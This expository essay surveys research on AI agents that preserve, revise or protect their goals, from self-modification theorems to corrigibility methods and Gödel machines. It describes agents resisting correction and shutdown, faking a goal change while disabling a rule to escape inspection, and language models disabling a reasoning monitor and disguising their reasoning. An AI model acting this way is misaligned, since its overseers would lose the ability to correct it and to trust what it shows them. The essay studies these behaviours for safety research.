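| Hedonistic | Whatever goal it will have at the time | By its present plan |
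| Ignorant | Its present goal | By its present plan, even after a change of goal |
| Realistic | Its present goal | By the policy it will really have after the change |

Their chess agent shows the difference. It has a command that sets utility to 1, the highest score in the model's range of 0 to 1.

The *hedonistic* chess agent sends the command because it then expects a total utility of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if the discount factor γ is 0.9. Playing good chess can't beat that. Everitt and colleagues prove that permanently setting its utility to 1 is optimal for a hedonistic agent in any environment, even for a version that correctly predicts its own later behaviour. Afterwards the agent might care only about surviving to keep receiving perfect scores, which could make it hard to stop, or it might not care whether anyone shuts it down.

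Miller and colleagues discuss a related case, in which an agent tampers with an internal gauge of its progress. They think its designers were wrong about its goal, which was always to get a high reading on the gauge. One could say the same of the hedonistic agent, which wanted high scores from whatever utility function it had.

The *ignorant* agent expects to go on playing chess as it now plans to, whatever it does to its utility function. Everitt and colleagues prove that two policies have the same value for this agent if they differ only in how they modify it. The agent may therefore change its goal or leave it alone, and it may damage its own circuits without expecting any loss.

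The *realistic* agent doesn't send the command, because it can see that an agent with a perfect score for every position has no reason to win. The theorem for this agent starts from a first policy that is optimal by its original goal. Every policy it later adopts will then also choose optimal actions by that goal. The proof works one step at a time:

1. Suppose the agent now acts optimally and considers a successor that would act worse, by the original goal, after some possible observation.
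2. The agent gives every possible observation some probability, so choosing this successor would lower the total it expects.
3. Keeping its present policy would avoid the loss, so an optimal agent does not choose the worse successor.
4. The next version of the agent is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies to it.

The agent can still make harmless changes, such as adopting faster code that behaves the same way.

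Hibbard had already proved that an agent that evaluates its future programs by its present utility function will not modify itself, but he assumed that it switches only for a strict improvement. He thought this reasonable, since an agent has no reason to switch without a gain. Everitt and colleagues show that a realistic agent stays safe even if it breaks ties at random. They point out that Hibbard's result also holds for ignorant agents, and in that case the tie-breaking assumption keeps the goal in place.

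An agent may preserve a goal that its designers didn't intend. The chess agent's original utility is the reward it receives, so it might tamper with the chess program to make it report wins that never happened. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the agent's utility function would stay the same.

### What the theorems assume

The result for realistic agents depends on several conditions:

- The agent judges the future by its present goal.
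- It knows what each modification would do to its later behaviour.
- It starts with an optimal policy.
- It can always choose to leave its goal unchanged.
- Its goal is indifferent to modification as such, so it neither rewards nor punishes a change of goal.
- What it observes depends on what it does in the world and not on which goal it has.

Hibbard also requires a constant discount factor and an environment that can neither read nor change the agent's program. An agent whose discounting changes over time may disagree with its later self about how long to wait for a reward, which gives it a reason to change its future behavior.

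In the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom allow, these conditions fail. An agent that wants to become compassionate has a goal that favors modification. If customers inspect the robot's goal before they trust it, the robot's observations depend on its goal. The resources needed to store a goal don't matter in the model, because the agent has unlimited memory and computing time.

Everitt and colleagues see drawbacks as well as benefits in goal preservation. If the designers got the first goal wrong, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop exploring its surroundings if exploration lowers its expected utility. And if its utility function changes as it learns, it will have an incentive to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. This last case is the closest to an agent with a goal-revision rule, whose goal also changes in response to what it learns.

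### Leaving the rule in place or deleting it

Suppose the delivery robot now earns 10 points per parcel, delivers 20 parcels a day, and will work today and for 100 more days. Tonight its rule will rewrite its goal to add a point for every minute it stays charged. There is a 70% chance that its future routes will be short (5 minutes of low battery per trip), so that it keeps delivering after the rewrite, and a 30% chance that they will be so long that it stays on the dock. It can delete the rule today, but that would take all day, and it would miss today's 20 deliveries.

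Under the robot's present goal, keeping the rule is worth 14,200 points (200 today plus 0.7 × 20,000 later). Deleting it is worth 20,000, all of it later. The table shows the totals each kind of robot would calculate.

| | Realistic | Ignorant | Hedonistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the rule alone | 14,200 | 20,200 | 151,200 |
| Delete the rule | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

The ignorant robot assumes it will keep delivering after the rewrite, so it sees no reason to lose a day's work deleting the rule. The hedonistic robot counts the points it will get for staying charged, up to 1,440 a day, and favors the rule, though it would prefer a command that gave it the maximum score directly. Only the realistic robot deletes the rule.

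A realistic agent that can remove the rule usually will. In this example, it does so whenever the chance of long routes is above 1%. A robot that plans imperfectly might have more use for the rule. If treating staying charged as an end saved it enough planning time to deliver 21 parcels a day on short routes, it would keep the rule as long as the chance of long routes was below about 5.7%.

Whether the robot keeps the rule can depend on when it comes to understand it. Suppose this happens only after the first rewrite, when the robot already stays on the dock for most of the day. It will then judge any further rewrite by its new goal, and it may delete the rule to protect that mistaken goal. Once the agent can stop the process, a designer can't rely on later rewrites to repair earlier ones.

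**If the agent cannot remove the rule**, the theorem no longer applies, because the agent can't choose to keep its goal. The rule guarantees that the goal will change, but not that the agent will cooperate, since it will still plan around the change. A guarantee of short routes would raise the robot's expected total from 14,200 to 20,200, so it would give up as many as 6,000 points, or 30 days' deliveries, to get one. It might also hand its parcels to another robot before tonight, or steer the evidence so that the rule picks a harmless means. The robot would be trying to manage its successor, as Petersen's Hortense does when she schemes to get her future self to the hospital.

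**If the agent does not foresee the rewrite**, it won't resist the rule. This may be usual for simple learning systems, but a designer can't count on it in a system that learns about itself as well as the world. An agent that can't foresee this rule's effects may also fail to foresee other damage it does to itself.

**If the agent's first goal rewards keeping the rule**, the agent has a reason to keep it. Without such a bonus, deleting the rule is worth 5,800 points more to the robot, so the bonus would have to be more than 58 points for each of the 100 days the rule stays in place. But the rule might overwrite the bonus or outweigh it with new ends, and a later version of the robot could then delete the rule. To prevent this, the designer would have to make sure the rule could not overwrite or outweigh the bonus, and the agent would then have at least one end that it never revises.

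A designer can sometimes avoid the rewrite by putting the condition into the original goal. Miller and colleagues give the example of an agent that pursues one goal if a mathematical conjecture is true and another if it is false. It doesn't need a new utility function when it learns the answer, although it might save memory by deleting the half it no longer needs. Similarly, a robot's original goal could be to deliver parcels and, if charging proves useful, to stay charged as well. Such a robot has no reason to avoid learning about charging, but its end is fixed in the same sense as a value learner's.

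### The timing problem

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish *means-rationality* (adopting suitable means to one's ends) from *ends-rationality* (choosing one's ends for reasons). The case for instrumental convergence relies only on means-rationality, because instrumental convergence is supposed to apply to agents with almost any ends.

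In one example from Southan and colleagues, slightly simplified here, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press it. On the second day she stops painting, but by then she no longer has the goal, so she isn't failing to take the means to any goal she has. Southan and colleagues conclude that she is never means-irrational.

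The *wide-scope* view of rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* discusses, gives this some support. On this view, rationality requires only that a person's ends, intentions and beliefs about means fit together. Someone who has an end but doesn't intend the means they believe necessary can comply by intending the means, dropping the end or giving up the belief. Critics object that these don't all seem equally rational, since giving up the belief seems worse than the other two. Even if dropping an end is a permissible way to restore consistency, it doesn't follow that Marian may arrange to lose an end while she still has it.

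The obvious reply is that Marian acts irrationally on the first day, because she wants the wall to be blue, knows it won't be unless she presses the button, and doesn't press it. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to deprive yourself of the means to your end, as Marian would if she threw away her paint. But they think losing the goal itself is different, because by the time the wall stays unpainted, a blue wall is no longer her goal.

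A critic can answer that means-rationality requires a person to take the necessary means, whether or not she fails. If Marian threw away her only paint, she would be irrational at that moment, even if a neighbour later finished the wall. Keeping the goal seems to be a necessary means, just as keeping the paint is.

The dispute is about what it means to have a goal. Another of their characters, Ronya, has the goal of eating cake whenever someone offers it. She drops the goal on Monday night and refuses cake on Tuesday. Dropping the goal went against it if on Monday she wanted to refuse cake as few times as possible over her whole life, but not if the goal applies only while she has it. Most models of planning agents give them goals of the first kind, and for those agents the delay objection seems right.

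A claim about what rationality requires doesn't settle what a planner will do. The realistic robot compares 14,200 with 20,000 and deletes the rule, without needing to consider whether leaving it alone would be irrational. Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they don't predict that agents will abandon their goals. They claim that means-rationality alone doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. If an agent keeps its goal because its designers built it to judge the whole future by that goal, the explanation depends on the design, whereas the convergence thesis was supposed to cover agents very unlike any we know.

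Some designs make an agent indifferent to being rewritten. A robot that cares only about today's parcels has no reason to prevent a rewrite tonight. In the example, a realistic robot leaves the rule alone if its discount factor is below about 0.77 a day, because the deliveries it would save are too far off to make up for the day it would lose. But a robot this impatient would also neglect any other task whose benefits take several days to arrive. The timing problem at least suggests that an agent can tolerate its own revision without being irrational, though the designer still has to build that tolerance in.

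### When others reward or punish a goal

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström develop the exception that arises when other agents respond to an agent's goal. They argue that an agent should change its utility function if and only if it expects the change to lead to a better outcome by its present utility function. Such a change usually makes sense only if the agent cares how others treat it and those others can at least partly observe its goal.

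An agent could have reason to change its goal when changing its behaviour would not be enough. If a different way of behaving would produce more paperclips, a paperclip maximiser could adopt it and keep its goal. But Miller and colleagues imagine a villain with a brain scanner who will shoot you unless your utility function changes, and no outward behaviour would satisfy this villain without a real change.

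In one thought experiment, programmers find that their paperclip maximiser has reached human-level intelligence and consider turning it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would expect it to break the promise once they could no longer turn it off. It therefore rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to its programmers' desires. This change serves its original goal, since it can't make paperclips if it is turned off. Because its goal has changed, it no longer wants to turn everyone into paperclips when it later becomes powerful enough to do so.

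For the same reason, changing its goal can help an agent bargain. Suppose two agents must agree on how to split $100 or get nothing. If one changes its goal so that it would rather get nothing than less than $80, and the other can see this, it will probably get at least $80. But if both agents make this change, neither gets anything.

People could use the same pressure to keep a goal-revision rule in place. Suppose the delivery robot's operators may inspect it tonight and will retire it if the rule is missing. Deleting the rule is then worth 20,000 points multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If the chance of detection is above 29%, the robot does better by keeping the rule.

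The agent would do better still by disabling the rule and making it look intact. Miller and colleagues expect agents in general to have this incentive, because an agent gains more by faking a change of goal than by making one. It might also actually change its goal but hide a program that will later restore the old one. After the change, the agent would judge by its new goal, so it would have reason to find and remove that program.

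Others can also press an agent to remove its revision rule. If a paperclip maximiser comes to value thumbtacks, a thumbtack maximiser has little reason to trust the change if the next revision could easily undo it. Customers and partners who rely on a robot's present goal may insist that it remove the rule.

A series of changes can also lead to a bad outcome by the agent's original goal, even if each change is an improvement by the goal it has at the time. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance, and each adopts a goal that gives equal weight to paperclips and thumbtacks. A powerful agent whose goal values thumbtacks and counts paperclips as bad then threatens war unless they adopt its goal. They agree, because by their shared goal the extra thumbtacks will more than make up for a universe without paperclips. The original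 paperclip maximiser has now voluntarily adopted a goal that counts paperclips as bad. It could have protected itself by accepting the first change only on condition that any later change also be an improvement by its original goal, but its ally might then have trusted it less.

How much an agent would change its goal depends on the competition it faces. Miller and colleagues think that an agent far more powerful than any other has little reason to change its goal because of other agents. Among many equally powerful agents, where a small disadvantage can be fatal, they expect the survivors to give up almost all of their original goals under certain plausible conditions. The survivors would converge on nearly the same utility function, suited to survival and to influencing their rivals. Goals that agents commonly pursue as means could then become ends they share, even if no one had installed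 a rule to make that happen.

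## Agents that can influence the findings that set their goal

An agent that cannot remove its goal-revision rule may still influence the findings the rule uses. Suppose the delivery robot has two means of completing its trips, staying charged and knowing the codes to customers' gates. Each night, its rule promotes whichever made more difference to that day's trips. The robot decides which trips to make and when to set out. If it starts every trip with a low battery and fails half of them, the rule will promote staying charged. If it keeps to streets near the depot, where any battery level is enough, the rule will promote knowing the gate codes instead.

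A robot that scores the future by whatever goal it will then have prefers the goal that is easier to satisfy. It could earn up to 1,440 points a day by staying charged on the dock, but might earn only 10 by learning new gate codes at a point each. It would therefore lose ten parcels today, giving up 100 points, to get the easier goal. A robot that scores the future by deliveries alone would also influence the findings, but in favor of the gate codes, because that goal won't keep it on the dock. Either way, the goal it ends up with depends more on the robot's preferences than on what helps with deliveries in that town.

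### Riggable and influenceable learning

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) work out how this kind of steering differs from real learning. Their agent learns its reward function while it acts. It ends with a complete history h of actions and observations, from which a learning process ρ assigns a probability to each candidate reward function R. The agent never directly observes the environment μ, which specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do.

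The process is *uninfluenceable* if the environment alone determines which reward function is right, so that the history matters only as evidence about the environment:

$$P(R\mid h,\rho)=\sum_{\mu}P(R\mid \eta,\mu)\,P(\mu\mid h).$$

Here η is a fixed function that assigns each environment a reward function, or a probability distribution over reward functions. The agent's actions can change what it knows about μ, but they do not affect η.

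*Unriggability* is a weaker property. A process is unriggable if the average of the reward functions the agent might learn, weighted by their probability, is the same whatever policy the agent follows. Otherwise it is *riggable*.

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this with a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent, whose answer is final. The same procedure has different properties depending on what the child believes about the parents:

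- **The parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what.** The process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent reveals the same fact.
- **Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss.** The process is unriggable, because both careers have a probability of one half whomever the child asks. But it is influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent settles the career.
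- **The child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor".** The process is riggable, and the child simply picks a career.

Suppose banking is the easier career to succeed in. Any outcome is worth 10 points under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. Suppose also that, in the riggable case, asking the mother subtracts 1 point under both reward functions.

| | Banker's reward | Doctor's reward | Reward the child ends up with |
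|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under both reward functions. But a child who maximises whichever function it ends up with asks the mother, giving up a point under both functions to control which one that is. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a guaranteed sacrifice of this kind, and that every riggable process leads to one under some relabelling of its reward functions.

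An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process. In another example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent will play chess as white or black, and the agent's reward is for winning with that colour. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it earns a point when its opponent wins. Each colour still has a one-half chance of being the side the agent wants to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap because losing at chess on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues show that any unriggable process behaves like some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible environments is large enough, but that uninfluenceable process may have different reward functions from those the designer intended.

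They also trained agents in a small grid containing both parents, money for a banker and a stethoscope for a doctor. Agents lost 0.1 points per step. They compared an ordinary agent with one whose goal was whatever the mother would say if asked, and scored both by that standard. When the mother was certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the ordinary agent walked to the mother and back to hear an answer it could already predict, and scored 9.5 points instead of 9.9. When both parents were certain to say "doctor", it avoided asking. That left its goal half banker and half doctor, so it took the money for an expected 4.9 points, but its true score was −0.1. The other agent took the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

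The delivery robot's rule is riggable because the robot can predict how its choice of trips will affect the result. London and Mohseni prove that pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility under broad conditions, but their agents can't foresee the direction in which their rankings will shift. The robot can, which limits what one can infer about it from their proof.

### Whose goal should count

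An agent may also influence the goals of the people it serves. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, ask which version of a person's preferences an AI system should then satisfy. The designers of a self-revising agent face a similar choice between its earlier and later goals.

Their model, a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, has the usual states and actions plus a variable θ for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can affect the next state of the world and the next θ. Each θ has its own reward function, so a person may score the same event differently at different times. If no policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have, the situation is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone must choose which reward functions to judge policies by.

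In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob scores the first showing at −100, but once converted, he scores each further showing at 100. If the system counts each showing by Bob's view at the time, three showings total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it does better by converting him. If it counts only his initial view, it leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, a system using his initial view would keep him one, and would convert him again if he ever changed his mind.

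A system that counts only a person's initial view may still change that person's goals. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. A system that serves this ambition encourages him to become one. He then hates the life, rating it −10 points a step, but the system keeps encouraging him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and each has a drawback.

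| Objective | Whose scores count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | It can pay to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | It can lock in old views or, as with Derek, cause misery |
| Natural shifts | The person as they would have developed without the system | It gives up improvements the system could help with, and can still encourage influence |
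| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, with no influence on their development allowed | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for one step | It favours clickbait and limits what the system can do |
| Privileged reward | One reward function chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it may still change the person |
| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, each at least as well off as under inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

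The mathematics doesn't settle the choice, since, as Carroll and colleagues point out, a different story with the same numbers as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. Changing the planning horizon doesn't settle it either. A short horizon can leave out the long-term damage that clickbait does to trust, while a long one gives the system time to benefit from changing someone. Carroll and colleagues prove that, with two reward functions and an irreversible change, real-time reward always favours influence over a long enough horizon if the changed person can give higher average scores than the unchanged person ever would.

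We can extend the model to an agent that revises its own goal by letting θ stand for that goal. The hedonistic agent from the previous section then maximises real-time reward, and the realistic agent maximises initial reward. ParetoUD gives a stricter test. If we use the old behaviour as the baseline instead of inaction, the delivery robot's new behaviour must do at least as well as the old, whether we count parcels alone or parcels plus charged minutes. Charging when there are no parcels to deliver would pass, as would changing nothing, but staying on the dock while customers wait would fail.

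### Making the goal a fixed unknown

One way to stop an agent from steering its goal is to make the goal a fact that it can learn but not change. Dewey's value learner takes this approach, and *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes a version that treats reward as evidence about the unknown utility function.

But uncertainty about its goal isn't enough to make an agent ask what the goal should be. In *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, Armstrong (2015) imagines an agent that gives equal weight to valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right, though it already predicts that the answer will be "cake". If it asks, it will bake a cake, worth 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split, so three deaths are worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Although the agent knows what it would come to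 value, it doesn't value it yet, so it avoids asking.

Armstrong's solution is a condition he calls *conservation of expected ethics*. If C(u) means that the utility function u is correct, then for every action a and every fact h,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[P(C(u)\mid h,a)\right]=P(C(u)\mid h).$$

Under this condition, no action may shift the agent's expected opinion about its values, even given some further fact h. Armstrong includes h because an agent might otherwise avoid hearing that the right option is whichever is harder. This news would leave cake and death equally likely to be right, but lower the agent's expected score from 1.5 points to 1. Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that meets the condition, and thought it might be too strong to be useful.

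A designer can also define the unknown goal badly. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) describes an agent that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. It would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *Embedded Agency* (2019) adds that an agent that correctly identifies what people value might still want to change those values to make them easier to satisfy.

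This approach could use instrumental findings. A designer could tell the robot to deliver parcels and also to pursue whichever means would be most useful for deliveries in this town under the best possible policy. Which means that is depends only on the town, so the robot's trips could reveal it but not change it. An unlucky month would give the robot a mistaken belief about its end, and later trips could correct that belief. But a robot whose goal-revision rule is completely uninfluenceable in this way amounts to a value learner with a complicated fixed goal, so it no longer revises its end.

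### Learning from what would have happened

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If an agent is told to maximise whatever reward function will be in an envelope in an hour's time, it can put its own reward function in the envelope. If it is told to maximise the reward function that *would* have been there had nobody switched it on, changing the envelope's contents doesn't change its goal. More generally, the designer picks a default policy and gives the agent the reward function it would have learned by following that policy.

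Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, apply this to a robot at a concert. The robot is meant to give wristbands to customers who look old enough to drink, and it later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A human checks 1% of customers, and the robot loses a point for each mistake found. The robot earns about 0.50 points per customer if it judges them by their looks and 0.99 if it gives everyone a wristband, so it does the latter. The remedy rewards drinks according to whether the customer would have had a wristband if the robot had always checked ID. The robot then gives wristbands and drinks only to people it believes are old enough. Always checking ID would be a poor policy, because the robot loses a point for each check, but the remedy uses it only as a reference for calculating the reward.

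The method needs a sensible default policy. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that it also takes away people's control over the actual result, since the real wristband no longer determines the reward. They suggest another version that counts drinks only for customers whom a human happens to check. The robot can't affect who those customers are or how old they are, but this version requires a suitable random event.

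For the delivery robot, the rule could promote whatever would have proved useful on a fixed timetable of trips. The robot would then gain nothing by setting out with a low battery, because its actual trips wouldn't affect the result. But somebody has to work out what would have happened on the timetable's trips, and the rule could take only those findings into account. If every trip on the timetable is short, the robot might discover on its own long trips that charging is essential, but that discovery wouldn't count. This method prevents the agent from influencing the result, but it excludes much of what the agent was supposed to learn from its own experience.

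### Compensating the agent for a change

Another approach lets the goal change but ensures that the agent neither gains nor loses from the change. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) introduced the idea with the example of an AI whose keeper has a finger on a detonator. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the keeper, unless it didn't care whether the explosion happened.

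A fixed reward for shutting down isn't enough to stop an agent from trying to influence whether its shutdown button is pressed. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent may accept a loss to keep anyone from pressing the button if the reward is too low, or to get someone to press it if the reward is too high. With too high a reward, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers shut it down. The reward has to match what the agent would otherwise have received.

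For a change from utility function u to v, Armstrong proposes

$$U = v-\mathbb{E}(v\mid u\to v)+\mathbb{E}(u\mid u\to u),$$

plus any constants left over from earlier changes. The formula subtracts what the agent expects to gain by its new goal and adds what it would have expected by its old goal if the change had failed. (He builds in a tiny chance of failure so that the last term has a meaning.)

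In the previous section's example, the robot expected 20,000 points from deliveries over 100 days if its goal stayed the same, and 151,000 points, mostly for charged minutes, if scored by its new goal. When the rule rewrites its goal, the robot receives compensation of 20,000 − 151,000 = −131,000 points. Its expected total is then 20,000, the same as if its goal had not changed. If it deleted the rule, it would miss a day's deliveries and gain nothing, so it leaves the rule alone. It also has no reason to steer the evidence towards charging or gate codes, because the compensation adjusts to whichever goal results.

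An indifferent agent won't protect the arrangement either. Armstrong notes that it might dismantle its off button for raw materials, and that it would sacrifice anything useful for its next goal to gain even slightly under its current one. The delivery robot might give away a spare charger that it will need only for its next goal, in exchange for one more parcel to deliver. Armstrong and O'Rourke add that an agent could delete the compensation without expecting any loss. They suggest letting the agent gain slightly from the change of goal to make the arrangement more stable.

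How the payment is calculated also matters. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that if the payment equals only what the agent expects after it has reached a shutdown button, the agent may still take a route that avoids the button. An article titled *utility indifference* reports that another version is now thought to be flawed, and advises being suspicious of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function, which Armstrong's formula also does.

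Compensation suits a goal-revision rule better than treating the goal as fixed but unknown, because it allows real changes of goal and doesn't depend on where the new goal comes from. But the robot is indifferent to what its next goal will be, so it also has no reason to make the findings accurate. It would skip an easy test of whether charging matters unless the answer helped with deliveries. Armstrong says a designer could add a preference for learning values, but this would upset the balance that makes the agent indifferent.

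### Goals that accept updates

The *Corrigibility Transformation* paper turns an agent's goal into a version that accepts changes from approved channels. It works as follows:

1. The agent gets a free option to refuse updates, so each action now has a version that refuses them and a version that accepts them.
2. For each action, the agent predicts the total reward it would collect under its original goal if it refused updates.
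3. That prediction becomes the reward for the action, whichever version the agent chooses, with a small bonus δ for accepting.
4. The agent receives this reward when it chooses the action, before carrying it out, and gives no weight to later rewards.

As a formula, the new reward is

$$R_C(s,a_i)=Q_G(s,a_0)+\delta\cdot\mathbb{1}[i=1],$$

where Q is the predicted total under the original goal G, a₀ is the version that refuses updates, and the last term adds δ only if the agent accepts. Suppose the delivery robot can drive straight to a customer or first stop to jam the receiver for updates.

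| | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Drive straight, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Drive straight, accept updates | 3 | 10 + δ |
| Jam the receiver, refuse updates | 9 | 9 |
| Jam the receiver, accept updates | 9 | 9 + δ |

With its original goal, the robot would drive straight and refuse updates. If its designers merely banned refusals, it would jam the receiver instead. With the transformed goal, it drives straight and accepts updates.

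The paper proves that the transformed goal gives the agent no reason to avoid approved updates, and that until someone requests an update, the agent achieves its original goal as well as before. The first result requires an original goal that doesn't favor the agent having one goal over another. The second also requires that the same action have the same effects whatever goal the agent holds, which fails if people can read its goal and respond to it. Blocking updates must also have at least a small downside for the agent, since it has no reason to avoid a way of blocking them that has none.

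In one experiment, agents in a grid had to cross a tile that triggered a shutdown request 90% of the time. Transformed agents accepted shutdown in 89% of runs in one setting and 92% in another, about as often as it was requested. Agents trained in four other ways accepted it in fewer than 10% of runs. In a second experiment, picking certain unripe fruit triggered a change of goal. The transformed agents came closest to the intended behaviour, but giving agents a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well.

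The paper also reports tests of three language models on coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. When the prompt set passing the tests as the goal and mentioned that the models could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73% of runs. With a prompt that described the transformed goal, they disabled it in 1%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated in about nine runs out of ten, as their original goal encouraged. Since the models got the goal from a prompt, the experiment doesn't show whether training could instil it reliably.

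An agent with a transformed goal can still do serious damage before anyone requests an update, or block an update by accident. Extending the guarantee to agents it builds requires an extra penalty and a list of the actions that would create agents that resist correction. The transformation also doesn't determine which updates are good.

A designer could make the goal-revision rule an approved channel, and perhaps also require a person's approval. The robot's reward is calculated as if it refuses the update, so it gains nothing by giving up reward to influence what the rule will promote. But if two routes are equally good for deliveries, its choice between them could still determine the result, and it has no special reason to choose the more informative one. The rule would also have to write each new goal in the transformed form, or the robot might accept one revision and resist the next.

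Promoting useful means creates another problem if the rule promotes keeping one's goals intact. The robot would then value having a particular goal, and the transformation would no longer guarantee that it accepts the next revision.

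## Checking a new goal before adopting it

A designer who lets an agent change its goals through an approved channel still has to decide which changes to approve. One option is to have the agent check each change itself. The strictest design of this kind is the Gödel machine, which accepts a change only with a proof.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts that run side by side. One part acts in the world and can use any ordinary learning method. The other searches for proofs. It starts from axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. They describe the computer, the program itself, whatever the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function u. For some candidate rewrite, the searcher tries to prove a *target theorem*:

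$$u(\text{switch to the new program now}) > u(\text{keep running the present one}).$$

If the proof search succeeds, the machine runs the candidate, which may replace any of the software, including the proof searcher and the utility function. Both sides of the inequality use the present utility function, so the machine adopts a new one only if the switch scores higher under the present one. Keeping the present program includes continuing to search, so a rewrite must also have higher expected utility than waiting for a better one.

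This prevents most means from becoming ends. Suppose the delivery robot is a Gödel machine considering a rewrite that adds a point to its goal for every minute it is charged. If all its routes will be short, it will deliver just as many parcels after the rewrite, so it can't prove an improvement. Schmidhuber also considers a relaxed version that requires only proof that a rewrite is at least as good as the current program, which would allow harmless rewrites. But the robot would then have to prove that its routes will stay short, because the new goal would make it stop delivering on long ones.

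The same reasoning applies to other means. A means promoted to an end differs from an ordinary means only where it no longer serves the old end, and pursuing it there does nothing for the old end and may harm it a lot. Promotion can therefore pass the check only because of a side effect, such as saving the robot planning time. Even then, the robot might do better to wait for a rewrite that makes charging a habit but drops the habit on long routes. Under the target theorem, that prospect counts against the promotion.

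A check this strict also rejects changes that would help. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove, whether because it lacks the axioms or the time. Moser and colleagues show that even for a very simple measure of performance, a check that demands proofs misses infinitely many real improvements. They also prove that no automatic check that always finishes can accept every real improvement and nothing else. Their proof constructs a program that runs the check on itself, then performs badly if the check accepts it and well if the check rejects it. The same limit applies to checks that make random choices, even if they are allowed to be wrong up to a third of the time.

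These results cover all possible programs, so they don't rule out a good check for a limited range of updates, or one that consults a person. An automatic check can also measure performance within a time limit exactly. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating such tests with a longer limit, to find losses that the usual limit is too short to reveal.

### The Löbian obstacle

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a further difficulty that arises when the new program will itself rely on proofs. A design *tiles* if agents with that design would willingly build successors that share it.

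Suppose the delivery robot takes a street only after proving from its axioms, T, that the street is safe. It wants to install a faster program that follows the same rule. It can't check every decision the new program will make, because it doesn't know which streets will come up. If it could work out all those decisions in advance, it would hardly need the new program. So it has to argue in general terms:

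1. The new program will take a street only if it has proved from T that the street is safe.
2. If T proves that a street is safe, the street is safe.
3. So every street the new program takes will be safe.

The robot can establish step 1 by reading the new program's code. Step 2 looks harmless, but the robot can't prove it from T. The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ", and □φ for the same claim expressed as a sentence within T. For any T that includes basic arithmetic,

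$$\text{if } T \vdash (\Box\varphi \rightarrow \varphi), \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi.$$

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ itself. If the robot could prove step 2 for Canal Street, it could also prove that Canal Street is safe, even if the street ends in a canal. If it could prove step 2 for every street, it could prove every street safe, and its check would be worthless.

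The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that is equivalent, within T, to "if T proves L, then φ". If T proved L, it would also prove that it proves L, and would therefore prove φ. T can itself prove that a proof of L would lead to a proof of φ. The theorem assumes that T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". From these two statements, T proves "if T proves L, then φ". This is equivalent to L, so T proves L, and therefore φ.

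The Gödel machine faces the same obstacle if its new program keeps using the same axioms to approve later rewrites. Schmidhuber argues that a proof of the target theorem covers all those rewrites too. But his theorem that the machine's rewrites are optimal assumes that the axioms are consistent, and Gödel showed that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

### Partial answers

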